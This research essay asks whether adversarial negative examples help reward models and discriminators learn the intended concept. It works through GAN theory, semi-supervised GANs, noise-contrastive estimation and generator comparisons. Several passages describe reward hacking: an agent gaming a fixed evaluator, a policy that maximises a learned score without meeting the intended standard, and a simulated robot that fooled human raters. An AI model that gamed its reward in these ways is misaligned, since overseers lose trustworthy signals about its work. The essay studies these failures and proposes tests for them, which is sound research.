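# Do adversarially generated negative examples help a learner find the intended concept?

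## The question, and how an answer can be tested

Much of machine learning consists of training a program to recognise something, such as a photograph of a real face, a document that answers a query, or a correct solution to a problem. The usual method is to show the program examples that have the property and examples that lack it, called negative examples, and to adjust it until it can tell them apart. One popular source of negative examples is an opponent, either a person or a second model, that tries to produce wrong examples the program will accept. These ought to be more useful than random ones, because each shows a mistake the program still makes.

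The idea now matters for reward models. A reward model is trained to score answers, and another model, the policy, is trained to produce answers that score highly. Designers can rarely define the property they want scored, such as correctness on questions that can't be checked mechanically, so the reward model has to learn it from examples. In the simplest setup, the good examples are a fixed set of answers written by experts, and the bad ones come from the policy, which can generate an unlimited number. As the policy improves, its bad answers get harder to tell from the good ones. Does training on them bring the reward model closer to the property its designers intended?

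Paul Bricman's proposal "Oversight Leagues" argues that adversarially generated negative examples can help, and would have an agent and an evaluator train against each other. Bricman's premise is that a capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator, so the evaluator has to keep learning, largely from the agent's latest attempts to game it. A commenter objected that this looked like a way to train a capable agent for a goal that is merely easy to measure. It is usually easier to measure what makes a person press the Like button than what the person prefers. Bricman replied that the agent could supply the evaluator with infinitely many examples of inaccurate preferences, but then quoted a third participant's doubt as a reason against the proposal. Many different end points of the process may agree with the initial examples, and the argument doesn't show that training will arrive at the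 one people want.

Bricman looked to generative adversarial networks (GANs) for evidence. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a discriminator mistakes for real ones, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Bricman counted GANs as evidence for the proposal because they closely approximate distributions nobody can write down, using an objective a computer can evaluate, and as evidence against it because their output still has defects. Bricman did not know how GANs compare with generative models trained on positive examples alone. That comparison matters because if those models do as well, the adversary contributes little to the GANs' results.

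The analogy is also imperfect because people who build a GAN usually want the generator and discard the discriminator, while the worry about reward models is about the part that judges. A generator can become excellent even if the discriminator that trained it ends up useless as a judge.

The *intended concept* is the property the designers want the learner to recognise. A *positive* is a training example labelled as having the concept, and a *negative* is one labelled as lacking it. An *adversarial negative* is made by a person or model trying to get the current learner to accept it as having the concept. A *hard negative* is picked from existing data, or made by a small edit, because it closely resembles a positive, and it doesn't require an adversary. For a search engine, it might be a page that repeats every word of the query but answers a different question. A *false negative* is an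 example that has the concept but is treated as a negative in training. Searching for negatives that resemble positives will probably turn up some false negatives.

The reward model described above receives *source labels*, which record whether a person or a model produced each example. Its designers hope that these labels can substitute for quality labels, which record whether an example is good.

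### One concept and one cue

In a simple example, each input has two yes-or-no features. C is the intended concept, such as "the answer is correct", and S is a cue, such as "the answer has the layout that experts use". Every positive has both features and every easy negative has neither. A rule has to accept or reject each of the four possible kinds of input. The training examples include only two of these kinds, so a rule can accept or reject each of the other two, and exactly four rules fit the data perfectly.

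| Rule | Both C and S | Neither | S without C | C without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| S | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| C and S | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| C or S | accept | reject | accept | accept |

All four rules would still fit if we added more examples of the same two kinds. Suppose an opponent finds a wrong answer in the experts' layout, and we add it to training as a negative. This rules out "S" and "C or S", which both accept it. The remaining rules, "C" and "C and S", disagree only about correct answers in some other layout. No correctly labelled negative can decide between them, because both already reject everything that lacks C. Only a positive with C but without S can do so, and an opponent who produces wrong answers never supplies one.

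On logic alone, adversarial negatives can rule out cues that a wrong answer can also have, but they cannot widen a concept that the learner has drawn too narrowly. An endless supply of them may still be useful, since real inputs contain many cues and each may need its own counterexample.

Logic determines which rules fit the examples, but not which of those rules a neural network adopts. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested this with almost exactly this example in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* Their inputs were sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the number 2 anywhere in the sequence, and the concept was one of four patterns, the hardest being that two neighbouring numbers match. Training started from 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. Jha and colleagues then added between zero and 100,000 cue-only negatives and, independently,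 between zero and 100,000 concept-only positives, and trained 1,191 small networks on the resulting mixtures.

The cue-only negatives made the networks better at rejecting cue-only sequences. In a regression over all the runs, they had no significant effect on accuracy at accepting concept-only ones. With the hardest pattern and ten or fewer concept-only positives in the data, adding negatives did not change the error on concept-only sequences, however many were added. When concept-only positives made up around 1% of the data, extra negatives could increase the error. Jha and colleagues suspect that the networks had by then switched to some other pattern that held in training but failed at test, such as particular pairs of numbers. For the three easier patterns, negatives did help with concept-only sequences, though their effect on cue-only sequences was three to five times larger.

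These networks were small and trained from scratch, and a pretrained language model might do better. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tried a related experiment on GPT-2, an early language model, using a learned reward. The learner was the policy, which had to write positive text when the prompt contained the concept and negative text otherwise. In one task the concept was a film rating above 6 out of 10, and the cue was the word "review" in front of the rating. Concept-only prompts never appeared in training. The model stopped following the cue when cue-only prompts made up 5% of the training data in the rating task, and half of it in a task with a harder concept. On concept-only prompts, Cruz and colleagues saw the improvement they had predicted only in the rating task. In the harder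 task, reward on prompts with both the concept and the cue dropped sharply when the share of cue-only prompts was large, perhaps because the model had come to act as if the concept were never present.

When several rules fit the examples, the learner's existing preferences determine which one it adopts. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this by fine-tuning language models on sentences that supported a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well, and concluded that pretraining can instil a helpful preference, but only with abundant data. The problem persists in models with much more pretraining. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the model Llama 3.1 8B a set of 200 arithmetic examples in which the answer was always two more than the first number and two less than the second. On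 test cases where the two rules give different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. Gao and colleagues broke the tie with information from outside the examples. They built plain-language statements of which number counts, and which does not, into the training objective, and accuracy on the chosen rule rose to between 96% and 100%.

### What a discriminator learns from source labels

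Every negative example so far has been truly wrong, but that isn't guaranteed for the negatives used to train a GAN's discriminator, or a reward model that counts all policy output as bad. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and worked out what the best possible discriminator does without that guarantee.

Write p(x) for the probability that the real source produces an example x, and q(x) for the probability that the model does. The discriminator returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real, when half of all examples are real and half come from the model. Its objective adds log D(x) for each real example and log(1 − D(x)) for each generated one. At any given x, then, the quantity to maximise is

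p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and solving for D(x) gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If p(x) = 0.6 and q(x) = 0.2, the best value of D(x) is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With natural logarithms, the objective is about −0.450 there, which is higher than at D(x) = 0.5 (−0.555) or D(x) = 0.9 (−0.524).

The formula has no term for quality. Suppose experts always answer correctly and use their standard layout 60% of the time. An early policy answers correctly only 20% of the time, but it later matches the experts exactly.

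| Kind of answer | Experts, p | Early policy, q | Best D, early | Later policy, q | Best D, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, expert layout | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Correct, other layout | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, expert layout | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Wrong, other layout | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Early in training, the discriminator separates right from wrong answers fairly well, because source and quality nearly coincide. But it scores one kind of correct answer 0.75 and another 1, only because the policy writes the first kind and not the second. The policy's correct answers are false negatives. By the end, q equals p, and the best discriminator returns 0.5 for everything that experts or the policy ever write. Neither now writes wrong answers, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined for answers that neither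 writes. An actual network would return some number for a wrong answer, but the formula for the best discriminator does not determine which.

Source labels can also do harm. In the first example, every expert answer has the expert layout. If the policy writes a correct answer in a different layout, training treats it as a negative with C but without S. Of the four rules, only "S" and "C and S" reject that answer, so the data now rule out the intended rule.

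All this describes an ideal discriminator. In practice, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out, nobody knows p or q, and the discriminator has to approximate the optimum from a finite dataset. It can overfit or underfit like any other classifier, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs warns, and the proof that the game converges does not carry over to real networks. A real discriminator might therefore keep some useful knowledge that the ideal one would lose, or might never acquire it. We can't work out which from the formula, and that is a reason to run experiments.

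The slide towards 0.5 is a current problem for language models. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a critic to tell expert answers from a policy's answers and use its verdict as the policy's reward. They observe that such a critic falls to random guessing against an optimal policy, and they report unstable training when it judges one answer at a time. To fix this, they show the critic an expert answer and a policy answer side by side and let it declare a tie. This steadies the training, but the labels still record only whether the expert or the policy wrote each answer.

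Another remedy is to change the labels. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling all expert text positive and all policy text negative encourages a critic to discriminate by style instead of by the quality of the reasoning. Their positives therefore include any policy solution whose final answer agrees with the expert's, and their negatives include expert solutions with inserted errors. In the two-feature example, the policy solutions supply the concept without the cue and the corrupted expert solutions supply the cue without the concept, which fills both open columns. The new labels still reflect quality, but Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that they are crude, since a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and a mostly sound one can miss it.

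### Three tests

High accuracy on new examples from the same source is very weak evidence that a learner has found the intended concept, because all four rules in the first table would score perfectly. Three other tests are more informative.

One is performance on data made a different way. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same sort but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which works on data from the process that made the training set and fails elsewhere. A trace of how the examples were made, such as a pattern the generator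 tends to repeat, can also serve as a shortcut. Such a trace is usually called an artifact.

The new data should cover both open columns of the table. Jha and colleagues warn that a test on the targeted error alone is likely to overstate the gain, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) shows the same problem in models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning on images with misleading cues greatly improved accuracy on other such images but reduced it on images without such cues. When fine-tuned on a mixture of both kinds, Llama 3.2 11B scored 68.9% on the misleading images, about ten points lower than after training on misleading images alone, but it did better on the images without such cues.

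Another test compares the learner with ground truth that was not used in training. If it had been used, agreement would show only that the learner fitted its labels. The test is easy for some tasks. Cai and colleagues trained only on expert solutions to puzzles in which the player must combine four whole numbers to make 24, and anyone can check the arithmetic afterwards. The critic's verdicts must also be compared with the arithmetic, because the number of puzzles solved measures only the policy. Human approval is a weaker standard because people can misjudge what they see. In one early experiment with a simulated robot, people watching a video sometimes believed that the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and rewarded it.

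The last test is to have a policy search for the answers that the learner scores highest, then check whether those answers have the concept. If the scores rise but the answers lack the concept, the policy is reward hacking, which means raising its learned reward without doing better by the intended standard.

This test and the one on new data reveal different faults. A policy that maximises "S" or "C or S" can perfect the layout and stop solving the problem. A policy that maximises "C and S" always gives correct answers, so the rule's defect, that it rejects correct answers in other layouts, shows up only on data made another way. That defect could be serious for a search engine, because users would never see relevant pages of an unfamiliar kind. It might matter less for a reward model, though the policy would never learn any way of being right except the experts' own. A good score on a fixed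 test set doesn't show that a rule is safe to maximise, because the policy can produce answers unlike any in the set.

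## GAN discriminators used as classifiers

A real discriminator may keep some of the useful knowledge that the ideal one would lose. We can test this by giving it a second task with a known right answer, such as naming the digit in a picture, and checking whether training against a generator makes it better at that task.

### Ten digits and a class for fakes

Suppose we have many thousands of handwritten digits but labels for only a hundred of them. Learning from such a mixture is called semi-supervised learning. The standard GAN method gives the discriminator K + 1 outputs, one for each of the K real classes (here K = 10) and one for generated images. Its objective has three parts:

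- for a labelled image, the log probability of the correct digit, given that the image is real
- for an unlabelled real image, the log of the total probability of the ten digits
- for a generated image, the log probability of the "fake" class.

After training, we ignore the "fake" output and take the most probable digit. The "fake" label records that an image came from the generator, so a perfectly drawn 3 gets the same label as a generated scribble. We test whether the network names digits correctly, and the "fake" label gives no direct information about which digit an image shows.

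Early users of this method noticed that generators that made better-looking images tended to produce worse classifiers. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) set out to explain why in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*. In their Proposition 1, the generator matches the real data perfectly and the discriminator can represent any function. For any classifier that is optimal on the labelled images alone, however badly it does on the others, some optimal solution of the full objective then makes exactly the same digit predictions.

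For the proof, suppose the classifier gives an unlabelled 8 a probability of 0.9 of being a "3" and 0.1 of being an "8". Halving both numbers leaves 0.5 for "fake", which is the best possible estimate because real and generated images are equally common everywhere. "3" is still nine times as probable as "8", so the network can keep misreading the digit without doing worse on its objective. Training might still find a better solution, but the objective doesn't favour one.

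### Filling the gaps between classes

Dai and colleagues concluded that a useful generator should produce examples that the real data leave out. The discriminator turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and each class occupies a region of the space of possible features. A *complement generator* produces points everywhere between and around those regions, within a boundary that encloses them all. For digits, these would include shapes halfway between a 3 and an 8.

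Generated points in the gaps between classes can force the network to classify correctly. Each digit's score is a weighted sum of the features, and the score for "fake" is fixed at zero. The argument assumes that training has succeeded, meaning that labelled images get the right digit, every real image has at least one digit score above zero, and every generated image has all its digit scores below zero. If the network misclassified an unlabelled 3 as an 8, the image's score for 8 would be positive, say 2. Some labelled 8 also has a positive score for 8, say 4. Because the score is a weighted sum, it would be 3 halfway between the two images' features and positive all along the line joining them. But the classes occupy separate regions, so the line must cross a gap, where the generator has put points whose digit scores are all negative. The score for 8 can't be both positive and negative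 there, so the network can't have misclassified the 3.

The proof relies on unlabelled real images, which are positives, as well as on generated negatives, so it is consistent with the earlier result that negatives can't widen a concept the learner has drawn too narrowly. Without the real images, the network could classify an unusual 3 as fake and still meet the proof's other conditions. The real images make the network classify the unusual 3 as a digit, and the generated ones then stop it from choosing the wrong digit.

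Dai and colleagues first tried the idea on two-dimensional points arranged in a pattern they call four spins. They built a complement generator by sampling uniformly from a box and deleting any point that fell on the real data. The resulting boundaries were almost perfect, and those between classes always ran through the region of fakes. The negatives helped because they filled the gaps, although no adversary had selected them to fool the discriminator.

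Uniform sampling would not work for photographs, since nearly every random grid of pixels looks like static. In practice the generator was usually trained by *feature matching*, which only requires that generated images have the same average features as real ones. On a simpler two-dimensional dataset, most of its samples landed between the classes in feature space, and classification was perfect. On the four spins, many landed on top of the real data. Wherever fakes outnumber real examples, the best discriminator classifies the real ones as fake. The generator can also collapse, producing only a few kinds of output, which leaves some gaps between classes without negatives.

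To fix these problems, Dai and colleagues added a term that spreads out the generated images and, on some datasets, a penalty on those to which a separate likelihood-trained model assigns too high a probability. They used 100 labels for MNIST (handwritten digits), 1,000 for SVHN (house numbers) and 4,000 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The table compares their results with those of virtual adversarial training, which has no generator. This method searches for the small change to an image that most alters the network's prediction, and trains the network to resist it.

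| Method | MNIST, errors in 10,000 | SVHN, % wrong | CIFAR-10, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching, rerun by Dai and colleagues | 85.0 | 6.83 | 16.14 |
| Dai and colleagues' best model | 79.5 | 4.25 | 14.41 |
| Virtual adversarial training, same discriminator network | 136 | 6.83 | 14.87 |
| Virtual adversarial training, larger network and an extra entropy term | not reported | 4.28 | 13.15 |

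The method improves on feature matching, with over a third fewer errors on SVHN, but most of the improvement came from making the generated images more varied. On SVHN, a term that spread out the features of the fakes cut the error from 6.83% to 4.63% by itself, and the whole gain on CIFAR-10 came from a similar term. The penalty on realistic images made almost no difference on SVHN, where the fakes were already poor. On MNIST, where the fakes were good, it reduced the number of errors from 85.0 to 79.5, and a stricter penalty reduced it to 77.7, but results varied by about ten errors from run to run. The MNIST results are some evidence that "bad" generators help, though much weaker than the evidence for varied ones.

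### Does the generator have to be bad?

Liu and Xiang (2020), in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?*, argue that the title of the 2017 paper doesn't follow from its proof, because rescaling the digit probabilities works for any generator. Suppose that real images are three times as common as generated ones at the misread 8. The best probability for "fake" there is 0.25, so the network can give 0.675 to "3" and 0.075 to "8" and be just as wrong as before. A bad generator therefore allows the same error as a perfect one. This seems right, so Proposition 1 can't be a reason to prefer bad generators, and the case for them has to rest on the argument about gaps.

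Liu and Xiang weaken the requirements of that argument too. For each real image that the network might misclassify, it's enough for the generator to produce one point on a line between that image and a labelled example of the wrong class, rather than fill every gap. They also show that, under the generator's own objective, the best generator would match the data exactly if the discriminator could be completely certain about every labelled image. Since it can't be, the best generator is slightly off, but in their one-dimensional test most of its output still overlapped with the real data.

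They add that every separate cluster of real data must contain a labelled example, a condition Dai and colleagues had left implicit. They tested this with three discs of points, two of which belonged to the same class. When one of those two discs had no labels, its classification varied between training runs. A learner can use generated negatives to tell that a cluster is separate from its neighbours, but not to tell which class it belongs to.

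That limit may help explain the results in *Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared the "bad" GAN with Triple-GAN, which trains a separate classifier and a generator that draws realistic images of a requested class. Both methods used the same classifier and generator networks. With 100 MNIST labels, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 99.17% for the bad GAN and 99.07% for Triple-GAN. With 50 labels, the bad GAN fell to 96.24% and Triple-GAN to 98.68%. With 20 labels, the bad GAN scored 68.12%. Triple-GAN scored 95.93% with labelled examples that Li and colleagues had picked by hand, but 76.78% with random ones. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, Triple-GAN scored 81.08% and the bad GAN 77.58%.

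So a good generator and a good classifier can coexist. Triple-GAN achieves this by using generated images as extra labelled examples of each class rather than as negatives. When labels are very scarce, extra positives of roughly the right kind appear to help more than extra negatives.

Complement generators have also been used outside image benchmarks. *ScarceGAN* (Chakrabarty, Talwadker and Mukherjee, 2025) describes a system, first published in 2021, that looks for players on an online gaming platform whose play has become harmful. The researchers had only 202 confirmed cases and held back 52 of them for testing. With the complement generator, 75.7% of the players the system flagged in the test set were true cases, and it found 72.5% of the true cases. With an ordinary generator, the figures were 60% and 62%. The difference in cases found is only about five people, so it is weak evidence.

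Two other groups of players provide a harder test. The first group was seven players who had come forward themselves, so the company's usual flagging process had not selected them. The system caught six of them on average. The second group was 186 players whom an older process had flagged and counsellors had then cleared. These players are natural hard negatives, and the system wrongly flagged 107 of them (58%).

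### Learning a density from noise

*Noise-contrastive estimation*, an older method, also trains a classifier, but here the classifier is the goal. The method learns a probability distribution by training the classifier to distinguish real examples from noise whose distribution the designer already knows.

With equal amounts of data and noise, the formula for the best discriminator is the same as in a GAN, D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), except that q is now the known density of the noise. We can therefore solve for p, the density of the data:

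p(x) = q(x) · D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

In practice the designer writes the discriminator as a formula containing an adjustable model of p, so that improving the classification improves the model. The model's values don't have to add up to one, because training can also estimate the constant needed to normalize them. If the noise matches the data exactly, D(x) is 0.5 everywhere, but p is still known because it equals the known q. A GAN discriminator that returns 0.5 everywhere provides no such description of the distribution.

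Which noise teaches the model most? It's natural to answer that the noise should be indistinguishable from the data, since that makes the classifier's task hardest. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, show that this is generally wrong. For a model with one adjustable parameter θ, the best noise has density proportional to

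p(x) · |∂ log p(x) / ∂θ|.

The second factor is the size of the Fisher score, which measures how much the model's log density at x changes when θ changes slightly. Good noise therefore lies where real data are common and where a small error in θ would noticeably change the log density.

Suppose we want to learn the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the centre slightly has almost no effect on the curve's height at its peak, so noise placed there is nearly useless. The height changes more on the slopes, and the best noise density is zero at the centre and highest one standard deviation away. If we want to learn the width instead, the best noise density is zero one standard deviation from the centre, because a slight change in width hardly affects the curve's height there.

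The formula assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family of models under consideration, that there is a great deal of data, and that the total number of real and noise examples is fixed. Chehab and colleagues prove it for cases where almost all the examples are noise or where the noise is already very close to the data. For the opposite extreme, with almost no noise, they have only an informal argument for concentrating the noise on a few points. The formula also did well between these extremes in numerical tests on bell curves.

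The practical gain from using the ideal noise may be small. In a follow-up, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2023) point out that noise identical to the data already does fairly well. With equal amounts of noise and data, its expected squared error is twice the theoretical minimum for that much data, and with ten times as much noise, it is 1.1 times the minimum. The ideal noise is also harder to produce than a perfect imitation, because its formula contains the distribution we are trying to learn. When only the overall constant is unknown, noise identical to the data is the best choice.

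An adversarial negative can be hard to distinguish from a real example without being informative. An opponent that produces perfect imitations maximises difficulty, but the learner gains more from examples where its remaining errors would affect how it classifies them. Even ideal noise only teaches the learner how common each kind of example is. If experts often use a certain layout, for instance, a perfect model of their answers will include that layout.

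### Forgetting old fakes

A GAN's generator keeps changing during training, whereas the noise in noise-contrastive estimation usually stays the same. Because the discriminator is normally trained only on the generator's latest output, it may stop rejecting earlier fakes.

Suppose the data is one-dimensional, with real examples at x = 0 and the generator's early fakes at x = 1. The discriminator computes a score of 2 − 4x and uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to convert it to a probability that the example is real. Real examples get 0.88 and fakes get 0.12. The generator then moves its fakes to x = −1, and the discriminator changes its score to 2 + 4x in response. Real examples still get 0.88 and the new fakes get 0.12, but the old fakes at x = 1 now get 0.998, so the discriminator rates them as more realistic than the real examples.

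A more flexible discriminator could use 2 − 4x², which rejects fakes on both sides. But it gives the same outputs as 2 + 4x on the current data, so nothing in training favours it. Only the old fakes would distinguish the two rules, and they are no longer in the data. If the generator then returns to x = 1, the two models can keep cycling without the discriminator ever learning that the real examples lie in the middle.

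The same weakness appears at a single point in training whenever the fakes cover too small a region. When Li and colleagues trained the bad GAN on SVHN, accuracy was 95.56% with batches of 100 images and 94.20% with batches of 400. They suggest that large batches made the generator collapse, which left the boundaries undetermined wherever it no longer produced fakes. The gains that Dai and colleagues got from spreading out their fakes fit this explanation. Neither group followed a discriminator through training to see whether it lost an ability it once had, so their results support the mechanism but don't show how much a typical GAN forgets.

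### Sampling a face and maximising a score

Generated faces are an example in a long-running argument about whether AI systems can learn human values. Optimists observed that neural networks had learned faces much better than sceptics once expected, without leaving out anything important, and suggested that values might be learnable too. Critics answered that the image a GAN rates as most face-like would be monstrous, and that the possible world a learned model of values rates as best might be monstrous too.

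Much of the dispute came from confusing sampling from a generator with maximising a score. To sample, we feed the generator random numbers and look at the image it produces. To maximise, we search through possible images for the one that a discriminator or classifier rates highest. One participant took a version of StyleGAN, a GAN well known for its invented faces, and set all its random inputs to zero, their most probable value. It produced an ordinary face, but that doesn't show what a search for the highest-rated image would find.

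The critics argue that maximisation matters because a system with a goal has to do something like it. Knowing what a typical essay looks like doesn't help much if you want to write a superb one, because you need a standard that still works on essays unlike any you have read. One critic predicted that maximising a discriminator's score would produce something at least as strange as the dreamlike images made by maximising image classifiers, but admitted not having tried it.

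The optimists replied that modern image generators work differently. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through many small corrections. A classifier can steer it towards a face, while its training on ordinary images keeps the result plausible. They thought an AI system could plan in a similar way. The critics accepted that this works for faces, but argued that it sacrifices some quality for typicality, which is a problem when the best plan is unusual. They predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor faces, however well a classifier steered it.

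The critics have the stronger argument about reward models, since training a policy on a reward is a search for high scores. But a GAN discriminator is an odd choice for judging whether an image shows a face. It was trained to separate photographs from the output of one generator, and every image it saw from either source was more or less a face. Its score can also depend on features unrelated to whether the image shows a face. StyleGAN's discriminator, for instance, systematically gives men with long hair lower realness scores than men with short hair.

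Two experiments come close to testing the prediction. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Amplifying The Uncanny* summarises a project in which artists froze StyleGAN's discriminator and trained the generator further, to make images that the discriminator would classify as fake. The faces went from realistic to uncanny to abstract. This shows that a generator trained on a fixed discriminator's score can leave the range of normal faces, but this generator was trained to lower the score, so unrealistic faces were to be expected.

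Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, searched for images that score highly on CLIP, which is not a GAN discriminator but a model that rates how well an image matches a caption. The usual search adjusts an image directly to raise the score, and tends to end in patterns that mean nothing to a person. Fort and Whitaker instead built each image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers together. This produced high-quality pictures with no further training of CLIP, so CLIP must encode a good deal about what things look like. A meaningless image from the usual search therefore shows that a scorer can give such images high scores, but it doesn't prove that the scorer has missed the concept. A policy in training will still take whichever route to a high score it finds first, and nothing in the score favors the route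 that leads to good pictures.

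## GANs and likelihood-trained models compared as generators

Bricman lacked a comparison between GANs and generators that learn from positive examples alone, but other researchers have often made one. These generators overtook GANs on images around 2021, and GANs never outperformed them on text. Briefly training a likelihood-trained generator against its own output can still improve it, at least by the usual measure, but that measure can easily improve without the output getting better.

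### Blurring and leaving things out

The standard way to learn from positives alone is maximum likelihood. The model assigns a probability q(x) to every possible example, and training maximises the average log probability of the real examples. This is equivalent to minimising the *forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over real examples, where p is the real distribution. If the model gives some kind of real example almost no probability, this average becomes very large. If the model produces rubbish that never occurs in the data, the average rises only because the rubbish uses up probability that real examples could have had.

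Suppose half of all real images show cats and half show dogs, and the generator is too simple to learn both well. It can either generate perfect cats and no dogs, or generate both, with blurry blends of the two making up half its output.

| Measure of error (lower is better) | Perfect cats, no dogs | Cats and dogs, half the output blends |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (maximum likelihood) | infinite | 0.69 |
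| Jensen–Shannon divergence (GAN with an ideal discriminator) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite |

Maximum likelihood favors the blends, and *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the blurry samples that likelihood-trained models can produce when their capacity is limited to this tendency. Reverse KL, which averages log(q(x)/p(x)) over the model's output, favors leaving out the dogs. The original GAN objective falls between the two. With an ideal discriminator, it reduces to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares p and q with their average and stays finite whatever the generator leaves out.

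The ideal GAN objective therefore favors neither outcome in this example, but real GANs are more prone to leaving things out. The generator learns only from the discriminator's response to images it has drawn, so if it never draws a dog, it gets no feedback on drawing dogs.

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, made the cleanest comparison of the two objectives by training the same network on each. They used a normalizing flow, a generator built from reversible steps, which let them compute the exact probability that it gives to any image. They judged its samples by the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier is confident about each generated image and the images cover many classes. These are their results on the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

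| Training objective | Bits per colour value on test images (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both together | 4.21 | 3.90 |

Training for likelihood gave better likelihoods, while adversarial training gave better samples. A model that treated all 256 possible colour values as equally likely would need 8 bits per value, and the adversarially trained network needed more than that to describe real photographs. Its likelihood also kept getting worse during training while its samples improved. On handwritten digits, combining the two objectives gave the best result on both measures, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

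Grover and colleagues then tested a crude baseline that places an identical bell curve around every training image. When the curves had a suitable width, the baseline beat the adversarially trained network on both likelihood and sample quality. Since the baseline does little more than memorise the training set, a good score on either measure is not good evidence that a generator has learned what the images have in common.

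### Images and text since 2018

Most later comparisons of image generators use the *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID). An image classifier called Inception-v3 turns each real and generated image into a list of 2,048 features. If the real images have average features μ_r and covariance matrix Σ_r, and the generated ones have μ_g and Σ_g, then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, and lower is better. If real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

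GANs led the field in the late 2010s, but their output had persistent defects. Nearly every image from the first StyleGAN had a blob resembling a water droplet, either in the finished picture or only in the network's internal activations. Adversarial training never removed the blobs, even though a discriminator should have learned to spot such a regular defect. Karras and colleagues, who developed StyleGAN, traced them to a normalisation step in the generator and removed them in StyleGAN2 by redesigning that step.

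GANs also left out some kinds of objects. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau and colleagues used a program that labels objects in pictures to compare real and generated images of churches. The generator tended to omit people, cars and fences altogether instead of drawing them badly. Nobody looking at the generated images one at a time would notice, because a church with no people in front of it is realistic.

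Diffusion models offered an alternative that uses no generated images in training. Researchers add random noise to a real image and train the network to predict the noise, with the squared error as the loss. When suitably weighted, this loss gives a bound on the likelihood. Diffusion models soon surpassed GANs in quality and diversity, according to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), and their training was more stable and easier to scale up. The table compares the two families on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. Zheng and colleagues compiled the earlier figures, and the two most recent come from *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026).

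| Generator | Family | Network runs per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (2018) | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| ADM (2021), without guidance | diffusion | 250 | 10.94 |
| ADM (2021), with guidance | diffusion | 500 | 4.59 |
| StyleGAN-XL (2022) | GAN | 1 | 2.30 |
| DiT-XL/2 (2023), with guidance | diffusion | 500 | 2.27 |
| CAT-H/2 (2026) | GAN | 1 | 1.56 |
| RAE + DiT-XL (2026), with guidance | diffusion | 500 | 1.13 |

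ADM, the model from Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), beat BigGAN-deep at this size only with guidance, which steers each denoising step towards images that better fit the requested class. Guidance improves individual images but also changes the distribution they come from, as Lin, Yang and colleagues point out in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026). The 2021 result therefore doesn't show that likelihood training alone matched the data more closely than a GAN.

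Later diffusion models need guidance less. Without guidance, the diffusion model EDM scores 1.79 on CIFAR-10, against 1.85 for StyleGAN-XL. Another complication is that many diffusion models, including DiT, work on compressed images, and the network that restores the full image was usually trained partly with a discriminator. That training can't fully explain the success of diffusion models, because SiD2, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, reaches 1.38.

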